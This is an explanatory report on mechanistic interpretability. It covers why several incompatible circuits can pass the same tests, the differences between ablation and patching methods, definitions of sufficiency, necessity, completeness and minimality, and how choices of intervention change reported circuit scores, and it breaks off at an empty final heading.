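# Reporting mechanistic claims about neural networks when several explanations fit the evidence

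## How several circuits can fit the same evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, which use arithmetic to transform them into an answer. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, often billions of them, but leaves no record of what any unit is for, so researchers try to work that out afterwards.

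Researchers who make mechanistic claims about neural networks usually study circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is proposed to produce a given behaviour. The components can be single neurons or larger blocks such as attention heads, which in a language model carry information from one word's position to another's. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It identifies 26 attention heads and groups them into seven classes by function. In its account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A mechanistic explanation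 consists of a circuit and an account of what its parts compute.

Several circuits can pass the same tests, even when they imply conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network. This makes it difficult for researchers whose proposed circuit passes to justify writing that they have found the mechanism, as most would like to.

### Interventions and faithfulness

A component can be active and contribute nothing, so observing it is not enough to show that it matters. Researchers therefore intervene by overwriting some of the network's internal values during a run and seeing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The common interventions on that prompt are as follows.

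| Intervention | What replaces the component's value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Set one head's output to zero and check whether the model still answers "Rome" |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Give the head its average output over many prompts about landmarks |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input | Give the head the output it had on some other landmark prompt |
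| Activation patching | Its value from a chosen run | Copy the head's output from "The Louvre is in" and check whether the answer moves towards "Paris" |

Zero, mean and resample ablation are all meant to remove a component's contribution, but they remove different things. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They switched to mean ablation, which removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what stays constant. For example, if a head passes on a name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many different activations and averages their effects.

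Resample ablation and activation patching are the same operation used for different purposes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the two names interchangeably. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) distinguishes them by where the replacement value comes from, which can be any different prompt for resampling but must be a designated source prompt for patching.

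Researchers can use these tools to measure a whole circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. In the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. This average is F(M) for the full model M and F(C) when only the circuit C is left intact. F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was within 0.46 of it, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

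Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, because the entire network is perfectly faithful to itself. A faithful circuit is therefore interesting only if it is also small or otherwise understandable. Two different circuits can also both score highly. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that contains two identical, separate circuits and gives the right answer whenever at least one of them works. Either circuit preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated, so a researcher who found one could report perfect faithfulness and never learn about the other.

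The same arrangement can make two sound experiments on the same network disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that switches on when either A or B does. Corrupting A alone in a normal run changes nothing, because B still switches C on, so A looks irrelevant. But A looks important when the experiment starts from a corrupted run, because restoring A alone brings back the right answer.

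This kind of redundancy is a minor problem, because a researcher who finds both parallel circuits can report both, which gives a fuller account than reporting either one alone. The problem is worse when the rival explanations cannot be combined.

### Identifiability, and what makes two explanations incompatible

The name for the problem comes from statistics. A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the observable data. In symbols, if θ₁ ≠ θ₂ then P(θ₁) ≠ P(θ₂), where P(θ) is the distribution of the data that the value θ implies. In the model y = (a + b)x + noise, we can estimate the sum a + b as precisely as we like with enough data on x and y. But no amount of data will let us determine a and b separately, because a = 1, b = 4 makes exactly the same predictions as a = 2, b = 3.

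Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, developed a general theory of this for models with finitely many parameters. He showed that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. In the example it is singular, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes nothing. Since the result is local, a nonsingular matrix rules out equally good parameter values only nearby, and there may be others further away.

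*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of identifiability to neural networks. The explanation takes the place of the parameter, and the tests that interpretability researchers accept take the place of the data. The explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if these tests are guaranteed to leave only one candidate, and non-identifiable if incompatible explanations can pass them all.

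Several explanations of a network are a problem only when they are incompatible, because having many true descriptions of one thing is normal and harmless. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in one explanation and then explain the firing itself in another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) emphasizes that mechanisms nest inside mechanisms, and that no single level of description is uniquely the mechanistic one. "This head copies a name" and a full account of the matrix multiplications inside that head describe the head at two levels. Both can be true, and the second explains how the head does the copying.

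Two explanations are incompatible when they concern the same behaviour of the same network at the same level, and cannot both be right about how the network produces it. Take the function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, then combine the results. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, then output 1 if either is true. The two methods are equivalent as definitions of XOR, but they conflict as accounts of the steps inside a particular network, because the first requires something in the network to signal that both inputs are on and the second includes no such signal.

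Two researchers can also propose conflicting circuits, each naming a different set of neurons as responsible for the same behavior. Or they can label the same neuron differently, with one saying it computes AND and the other saying it computes OR, even though both mean the neuron doing the same job.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations rather than checking a matrix, as Rothenberg did. They trained multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next, to compute Boolean functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation and test each one. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a four-row table describes the behaviour completely, and there is no further data that could settle which explanation is right.

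Méloux and colleagues tested the two broad approaches that interpretability researchers use. The first, which they call "where-then-what", is to find the circuit and then interpret it. For the XOR network, they went through the possible subnetworks and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subnetworks that still gave the network's answer on all four inputs when everything else was removed.

An interpretation of a circuit assigns each of its neurons a logic gate (AND, OR and so on) and a way of reading the neuron's activation as 0 or 1. It is consistent if the gates and the readings agree on every input. For example, a neuron labelled AND must read as 1 when both of the signals feeding it read as 1, and as 0 otherwise. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. That makes about 45,500 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation for one tiny network and a table of four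 rows.

In the second way of working, "what-then-where", a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry its intermediate results. A mapping links each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons. To test the mapping by intervention, the researcher copies in those neurons' values from a run on another input, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. The mapping is perfect if the outputs always agree, and minimal if it uses no more neurons than it needs. For two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect minimal mappings in the XOR network.

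This second count is far smaller but seems more troubling, because the mappings passed a test that examines the network's internals. The 85 circuits only had to match outputs, which a sceptic could dismiss as a weak test. The internal test was meant to settle which algorithm the network implements and where, but more than one algorithm lined up with the network, and a single algorithm lined up with different places in it.

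The figure of 535.8 deserves more caution because the number of explanations depends on how finely one divides them, and the division here is very fine. The paper's appendix lists explanations of a second XOR network, and two of them differ only in the label on one gate. Strictly speaking, they are incompatible, but a researcher who only wanted to know which neurons matter would call them the same explanation. By that standard the total would be considerably smaller, but still more than one, because the 85 circuits include different parts of the network regardless of how the gates are labeled.

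Méloux and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond the original XOR network. As the networks grew, one median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and the other from 8 to 3,700, and the counts for the larger networks are only lower bounds. Varying the number of tasks a network had to learn changed the counts but did not make the explanations identifiable, even though a network with more tasks might be expected to have fewer spare parts and so leave less room for rival explanations. In just part of a network that classifies digits, a less artificial task than a logic gate, they found 3,209 circuits.

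These toy experiments are far removed from modern language models. The networks have to be tiny so that candidate explanations can be enumerated, and the interpretations are built from logic gates, which real networks may not use. It is hard to say whether these limits make the problem look better or worse than it is. A behaviour with four inputs places few demands on an explanation, and a language task with thousands of varied prompts should eliminate many candidates that pass the tests here. But a larger network also has vastly more subnetworks that could serve as candidates, and the trend with size suggests that scale will not help. The experiments show that the accepted tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. They can't show how often uniqueness fails in practice, though Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and Yavuz have since found alternative circuits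 or groups of neurons in language models.

### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

In a successful circuit search, researchers ablate everything outside a set of components and the behaviour survives. This one example proves that a circuit with this property exists. Calling it "the circuit for this task" also claims that there is no other, which the experiment did not test because it examined only one candidate.

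Showing that a circuit is unique would take a different kind of evidence, such as an exhaustive search. This was possible in the XOR network, where it found 85 circuits, but it is infeasible in GPT-2 small. That model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, so even a researcher who ignored every other component and every connection would have to check 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. In practice, researchers use search methods that, as Makou and colleagues note, typically return a single circuit for a behaviour. Because researchers usually haven't looked for other circuits, the fact that a paper reports only one is very weak evidence that no others exist.

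The stronger wording is still common. Makou and colleagues cite "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task) and "the induction circuit" as examples, and Méloux and colleagues collect more in an appendix. "The IOI circuit" can be harmless shorthand for the circuit that Wang and colleagues published, without implying that there are no others, but "the circuit responsible for the behaviour" is harder to excuse as shorthand.

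Whether two papers disagree can depend on whether they report "a circuit" or "the circuit". Suppose two teams study the same network and find different sets of neurons, each of which preserves the behaviour when the team ablates everything else. Both teams can correctly report a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour. But if each claims to have found the circuit, at least one is wrong, and they cannot determine which from the tests they ran.

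## Claiming a sufficient mechanism rather than the mechanism

Both teams can defend the claim that they found "a circuit sufficient for B under these tests", where B is the behaviour. The main advantage of this wording is that later discoveries cannot make it false. Finding a second circuit would disprove "the circuit responsible for B" but not "a circuit sufficient for B". The two teams' results can also be combined, so a reader of both papers learns that the network contains at least two such circuits.

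The weaker wording is also closer to what researchers test. Heimersheim and Nanda write that they typically do not claim to have found the smallest set of components responsible for a behaviour, and test only that the set is sufficient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" among the common gaps between what interpretability papers imply and what their evidence supports.

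The words "under these tests" belong in the claim because the result can change with the prompts and the kind of ablation. The word "sufficient" needs more care because papers use it for two different experimental results, and a circuit can be sufficient in either sense without being complete.

### Five properties of a circuit

As before, F(M) and F(C) are the average scores of the full model and of the circuit alone. M∖K is the model with the components in K ablated. C∖K is the model with both those components and everything outside the circuit ablated.

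- C is sufficient to preserve the behaviour if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- C is necessary if F(M∖C) is low, so that the behaviour fails without C even though the rest of the model is intact.
- C is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.
- C is unique if no other set of components passes the same tests.

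The formulas for completeness and minimality come from Wang and colleagues. If a circuit is complete, ablating the same components in the circuit and the full model should lower both scores by similar amounts. If the model's score falls less, the model contains something useful that the circuit lacks.

Completeness includes sufficiency and necessity as special cases. If K is empty, the formula reduces to |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the test for sufficiency. If K is all of C, the formula compares an empty circuit with M∖C. An empty circuit cannot do the task, so completeness requires F(M∖C) to be low too, which means C is necessary.

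A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary without being complete. Suppose a model gives the right answer when A works and at least one of B and D works. The circuit {A, B} preserves the behaviour, and ablating it leaves only D, which cannot produce the right answer alone. But if B is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is left with only A and fails, while the model still has A and D and succeeds. The circuit is missing D, and the tests for sufficiency and necessity would not have detected this.

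A component passes the minimality test if removing it has an effect in at least one damaged version of the circuit, even if removing it from the undamaged circuit changes nothing. Yavuz uses a stricter definition, in which a set is minimal if none of its proper subsets has the required effect. Uniqueness is only worth testing among circuits with no unnecessary components, because adding an idle component to any sufficient circuit produces a different sufficient circuit.

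### The tests on an OR network and an AND network

Two toy networks illustrate the differences. Each has two components, A and B, which are both on for the prompts of interest. The OR network gives the right answer if at least one of them is on, and the AND network only if both are. Ablation switches a component off. F is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so F(M) is 1 in both networks.

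| Test | OR, C = {A} | OR, C = {A, B} | AND, C = {A} | AND, C = {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to preserve | Passes: F(C) = 1 | Passes: F(C) = 1 | Fails: F(C) = 0 | Passes: F(C) = 1 |
| Necessary | Fails: F(M∖C) = 1 | Passes: F(M∖C) = 0 | Passes: F(M∖C) = 0 | Passes: F(M∖C) = 0 |
| Complete | Fails at K = {A} | Passes | Fails at K = ∅ | Passes |
| Minimal (Wang and colleagues) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
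| Minimal (strict) | Passes | Fails: {A} is enough | Fails: does not preserve the behaviour | Passes |
| Unique among strictly minimal circuits | Fails: {B} is another | Fails: not strictly minimal | Fails: not strictly minimal | Passes |

A researcher who finds {A} in the OR network has found a circuit that preserves the behaviour, since the network still gives the right answer with only A intact. But {A} isn't necessary, because B is enough to produce the right answer when A is removed. Completeness fails at K = {A} because removing A from the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, while removing A from the model leaves B, which scores 1. In the AND network, {A} is necessary but can't produce the behaviour by itself.

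The pair {A, B} in the OR network is minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition but not under the strict one. Removing only A from the pair doesn't change the score, because B is sufficient on its own, so under the strict definition the pair is twice as big as it needs to be. But if the researcher removes B first, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0, so A passes Wang and colleagues' test, and B passes by the same argument. They designed the test to allow this result because they want an explanation to include both of the model's parallel routes. Two papers could therefore both report a "minimal" circuit for this network and name different components.

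{A, B} is also the only complete circuit in the OR network, so requiring completeness removes the ambiguity between {A} and {B}. This isn't a general solution, because completeness concerns which components belong in the circuit. Two researchers can agree on that and still disagree about what each component computes, as with the hundreds of gate labellings for each XOR circuit.

Each OR gate in a larger network multiplies the number of circuits that pass a faithfulness test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, whose inputs each contribute separately to the output. The paper proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the connections into each AND and ADDER gate, but only one connection into each OR gate, which can be any of them. If a network had ten independent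 OR gates with two inputs each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits.

The same paper uses "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues. Its smallest complete circuit includes every connection into each OR gate but only one into each AND gate. Those are the connections one would have to cut to make the behaviour fail, so completeness in this sense seems closer to what this report calls necessity.

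Both kinds of gate have counterparts in language models. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND structures can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, as with backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. One would expect both results if OR-like redundancy were common in factual recall.

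Backup components in real networks compensate less completely than those in the toy gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups restore about 70% of the lost contribution, which leaves 30% of the original effect visible. A component with a backup will therefore often look somewhat necessary, so researchers have to report how far the score fell rather than a pass or a fail.

### Why researchers can only sample completeness

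A circuit with n components has 2ⁿ subsets, and completeness is a claim about all of them. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have 67,108,864 subsets. To test each one, a researcher would have to knock it out of both the circuit and the full model, then run both on many prompts. At one second per subset, this would take a little over two years. A circuit of 40 components would take about 35,000 years at the same speed. Each extra component doubles the work, so doubling the hardware only makes room for one more component.

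Wang and colleagues instead sampled subsets in three ways. They drew some at random, removed whole classes of heads with the same function, and ran a greedy search that added components to K one at a time to maximize the gap between circuit and model.

Removing random subsets is a poor way to expose backups. If the gap appears only when ten particular components are all removed, and a random subset includes each component with probability 1/2, then it includes all ten with probability 1/1,024. A researcher who draws ten subsets has about a 1% chance of seeing the gap. Removing a whole class works better if the researcher has grouped the heads correctly, because backups tend to replace heads that share a function. The greedy search doesn't require this grouping, and in the indirect-object circuit it found large gaps that the other two methods had missed.

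Testing a sample of subsets cannot show that a circuit is complete, because a single untested subset with a large gap would make it incomplete. A researcher can defend the claim that a particular search over subsets found no large gap. That claim is stronger the more likely the search was to find such a gap if one existed.

### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Most circuit searches begin with single components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways to test a component, which they call denoising and noising. Both use a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. In denoising, a researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and copies in the component's value from the clean run. If the behaviour comes back, the component was sufficient to restore it. In noising, the researcher copies the component's value from the corrupted run into the clean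 run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it.

Each operation misses a different kind of gate. In the OR network, corrupting A has no effect because B still produces the behaviour, but restoring A brings the behaviour back. In the AND network, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted. So a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time can conclude that neither part of an OR gate matters, and one who only restores them can conclude the same about an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves more generally that, in circuits made of its three gates, corrupting recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, restoring does the reverse, and either one recovers the ADDER gates.

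Restoring a component can also bring a behavior back without revealing the rest of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Corruption experiments show that the head, the neuron and the representations of the two words are all necessary, but restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back.

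Copying in the neuron's clean value restores "Prize" on its own only because that value already contains the results of the earlier steps, including what the head computed in the clean run. If the researcher instead left the neuron intact and ablated everything before it, the neuron would have no useful input and the model would not produce "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda describe a set of components that restores a behaviour as a cross-section of the circuit. Such a set can be much smaller than the circuit needed to produce the behaviour from the prompt.

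### Sufficient to preserve and sufficient to change

Papers often call a component "sufficient" in two different senses. It can mean that putting the component's clean value into a corrupted run changes the output, or that the component preserves the output when everything else is removed. The neuron in the Nobel example is sufficient only in the first sense.

Joshi and colleagues use the word in the sense of change. In their account, activation patching on a set of components S shows that

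E[p(y | do(h_S := h′), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

where x is a prompt, y is the output, E averages over prompts, and do(h_S := h′) means that the researcher has set the values of S to h′. In words, overwriting S shifts what the model outputs on average. They call S a "control handle", which is an apt name, because the result tells people where they can push on the model and leaves open how the model normally reaches its answer. When Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers test only whether a circuit is sufficient, they mean that the circuit can carry the behaviour by itself.

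| Experiment | Result | Supported claim about C |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside C | The behaviour survives | Sufficient to preserve |
| Ablate C and leave the rest | The behaviour fails | Necessary |
| Copy clean values of C into a corrupted run | The behaviour returns | Sufficient to change (here, to restore) |
| Copy values of C from another prompt into a normal run | The answer moves towards the other prompt's answer | Sufficient to change |

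The toy networks show how far apart the two senses are. In the OR network, {A} is sufficient to preserve the right answer, but ablating it changes nothing. In the AND network, ablating {A} is sufficient to change the answer, but {A} cannot preserve it. If the change in question is that ablation breaks the behaviour, "sufficient to change" is simply another description of necessity as defined above. A reader who sees "sufficient" in two abstracts could be looking at opposite results. (Joshi and colleagues reserve "necessary" for a stronger, counterfactual claim about individual inputs.)

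Recent work on neurons includes experiments of both types. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested preservation. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the researchers kept the most active neurons in each layer at each word and set the others to zero. When they kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The neurons they kept differed from word to word, so they do not form one fixed circuit, but the experiment did test what the model can do without the rest of its neurons. A demonstration from the same company, Goodfire, tested change instead.

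### How many neurons it takes to turn Scar into Simba

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons in modern networks are understandable. In a demonstration from the essay, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Goodfire traced which parts of the network contributed to the answer and picked out a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba" and its probability for "Scar" fell to 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability stayed at 0.91.

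This is a proper causal experiment with a sensible control, and it shows that the group matters. Yavuz asked how much of such a group the change requires, such as whether four of the neurons, or a different four, would have been enough. The public write-up does not report how smaller parts of the group behave, so Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three smaller models from different families.

Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must get from the film to Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. The analysis included only questions that a model could answer both as a whole and one step at a time. For each of these, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion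 King?"). The margin is the raw score for the right answer minus the score for the bridge, and the answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, and Yavuz did so for every question.

| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, range (median) | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
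| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1–6 (4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1–8 (2) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1–7 (2) | 7 of 8 |

In Yavuz's experiments, removing selected groups of neurons usually flipped a model's answer, while removing twelve random neurons never did. But the selected groups were almost always bigger than necessary. On the Lion King question, removing four neurons was enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, and on some other questions removing one was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets, and removing either one was enough to flip the answer. Yavuz concludes that a statement like "removing these 18 neurons changes the answer" shows that a sufficient intervention exists, but doesn't describe the necessary mechanism.

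The disjoint subsets look more like parts of an ADDER gate than like two rival mechanisms or an OR gate with a main part and a backup. The neurons' effects built up gradually, and a formula that added their individual effects and scaled the sum down somewhat fitted the subsets well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). If the effects added exactly and none worked against the others, a group would contain two disjoint flipping subsets only if its total effect was more than twice the margin. The combined effects actually fell a little short of the sum, so a total somewhat below twice the margin can be enough. Whether disjoint subsets exist still depends largely on how far the group's total effect exceeds the margin.

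This would also explain a link with the model's confidence, since two separate subsets can more easily each overcome a small margin. When the initial margin was below 4, 13 of 15 flipped cases had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz labels the analysis exploratory, since he chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, and the questions with small margins may differ from the others in other ways. Qwen had the largest margins and the fewest disjoint subsets, so differences between the models could account for part of the pattern.

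So the study is good evidence against treating a group of neurons as an indivisible unit, but weaker evidence that the models contain incompatible mechanisms, because two subsets that contribute to one sum can both be part of a single explanation. The counts could also be too low or too high. Yavuz searched only within the 12 selected neurons, so each model may have many more flipping sets elsewhere. He also identified the disjoint pairs from the margin, without checking that the model would write the bridge as its answer. In the one case where he checked several small subsets that way, the Lion King question in Qwen, all four shared the same two neurons.

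Some of the change also had little to do with Simba. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by roughly 85% to 92% of its original size in the median case. That was not quite enough to flip the answer, but it accounts for a good part of the effect. It appears that the neurons' normal values support "Scar" and that almost any replacement weakens that answer somewhat. Yavuz also did not test whether the 12 neurons could preserve the answer "Scar" with the rest of the model ablated. All of the evidence is about changing the answer, and when he asks how much of a group is "necessary", he means necessary for the flip.

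### Whether "sufficient" says enough

One objection to this caution is that it leaves almost nothing to report. The entire model is also sufficient for B, so finding a sufficient mechanism hardly explains B.

The objection holds when researchers report only that a circuit is sufficient, but they can also report its size. A sufficiency claim becomes informative when the circuit is small, because few small sets of components could pass the test. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging circuits by the trade-off between size and performance, and say that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

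A paper should report the size of a sufficient set of neurons both as a count and as a share of the model's neurons, because one can rise while the other falls. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per word various models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, which leaves far more neurons for anyone who has to read through them.

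Testing whether a circuit is necessary is informative either way. If a circuit preserves the behaviour and the behaviour fails without it, the rest of the network has no adequate substitute. If the behaviour survives the circuit's removal, something else in the network can produce it, and the researcher knows to look for it. A minimality test shows that the circuit has no unnecessary parts, provided the paper says which definition of minimality it used. A full claim might read: "These 12 heads keep 85% of the model's score on these prompts when we replace all other heads with their average outputs. Ablating the 12 lowers the score to 20%. No smaller subset that we tried keeps more than 60%, and we did not search for other circuits." This claim is substantive, and it would remain true if someone discovered a second circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,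 propose a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, which could make such statements easier to compare between papers.

A small, sufficient circuit can still be one that the model doesn't normally use. Backup heads, for example, do little in an ordinary run but take over when the usual heads are missing. If a researcher ablated the usual heads and kept the backups, the behaviour might persist. The backups would then be a sufficient circuit, but one that the ablation itself had activated. Measuring the circuit's size would not reveal this, and testing for necessity might not either, because the usual heads also look dispensable when backups can replace them.

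An experiment that leaves the rest of the model running as usual helps here. The path patching method of Wang and colleagues can do this by changing one head's output along its direct route to the final answer while holding the other heads at their normal values, so the change does not affect the backups. The effect should be large for a head that carries the behaviour in ordinary runs and small for a dormant backup. Claiming that the model uses a circuit, and not merely that the circuit would be enough, also requires a measurement of this kind.

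## Stating the interventions and inputs behind a claim

A claim that a circuit is sufficient "under these tests" is incomplete until the researcher specifies the tests. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit comes from one version of the test, and other reasonable versions give scores above 100% or below zero. Every circuit claim should therefore be tied to a stated intervention distribution, meaning the inputs, replacement values and type of intervention used to measure the effect.

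### The score as an average

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the quantity behind a circuit score a general form:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X ∼ D and I ∼ Π.

X is an input, and D is the distribution of inputs that the claim covers. I is one intervention, a choice of what to overwrite and with what, and Π gives the probability of each choice. Y is the score of a single test, from 0 to 1, and E is the average score over random draws of X and I. θ is the estimand, the exact quantity the researcher wants to know, which a finite number of runs can only estimate. Asiaee calls Π alone the intervention distribution, but changing D can alter θ just as much, so a complete statement must specify both D and Π.

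Barez and colleagues define the average effect of a set of components S on a behaviour B in a similar way:

s(S, B) = E[M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S set to h̃)].

The average is over prompts x that represent B, f is the model, M is the metric, and h̃ is the set of replacement values. The result depends on h̃, but h̃ is missing from the notation s(S, B) and from sentences like "these heads matter for B". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a word such as "circuit" or "mechanism" can therefore refer to different estimands in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare.

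One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much Π can matter. The original network classified handwritten digits, and a simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In each trial, Asiaee replaced each kept unit's value on one image with its value on another, with probability p, in both networks, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer. With one simplification method, they agreed in 98.4% of trials at p = 0.1 and in 55.9% at p = 0.5. The two networks were the same at both values of p, but "the simplified network is faithful to the original" fairly summarizes only the first result.

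### The choices behind the 87% figure

A researcher has to name at least seven things to pin down a circuit score. For Wang and colleagues' 87%, they are as follows.

| What to state | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order |
| Type of ablation | Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit |
| Source of replacement values | The same templates filled with three different names, about seven sentences per template |
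| Metric | The circuit's average gap between the right and wrong names' raw scores, as a percentage of the full model's |
| Token positions | Each head stays intact only at the words where the circuit includes it |
| Unit of analysis | Whole attention heads, not the connections between them |
| Size threshold | 26 heads, picked by hand and not by a numerical cut-off |

Miller and colleagues changed these choices one or two at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating heads at every word. Computing the averages over more sentences raised the score, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as specific connections at specific words, and the version that best matched this description had a median score well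 over 100%.

The result also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by calculating the percentages first. Scores varied widely between prompts, with some reaching tens of thousands of percent, so "the circuit reproduces the behaviour on average" was a safer claim than "the circuit reproduces the behaviour".

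Researchers had little shared practice to follow. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same.

Which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation used, even when the model's algorithm is known exactly. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny model compiled from a program instead of trained. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because researchers had compared their resampling-based results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three recovered the resampling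 circuit perfectly.

The example is convincing because the model is already fully understood. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, and researchers often decide this without noticing when they choose a type of ablation. In the Mary-and-John task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that is taken as given.

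Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already found a similar dependence on the corrupted prompt in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One can corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name, or by replacing the name with "The Colosseum". When they restored groups of layers in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. Replacing the name gave a peak two to five times lower, which hardly stood out. The two methods also identified different attention heads in the indirect-object task.

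Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never normally enters. One early head normally helps with the indirect-object task by detecting a repeated name, but under noise it appeared to harm performance. That head reads the noisy input directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise. The amount of noise also matters, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that varying it in GPT-2 small changed which components were in the circuit.

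### Zeroing and swapping the same twelve neurons

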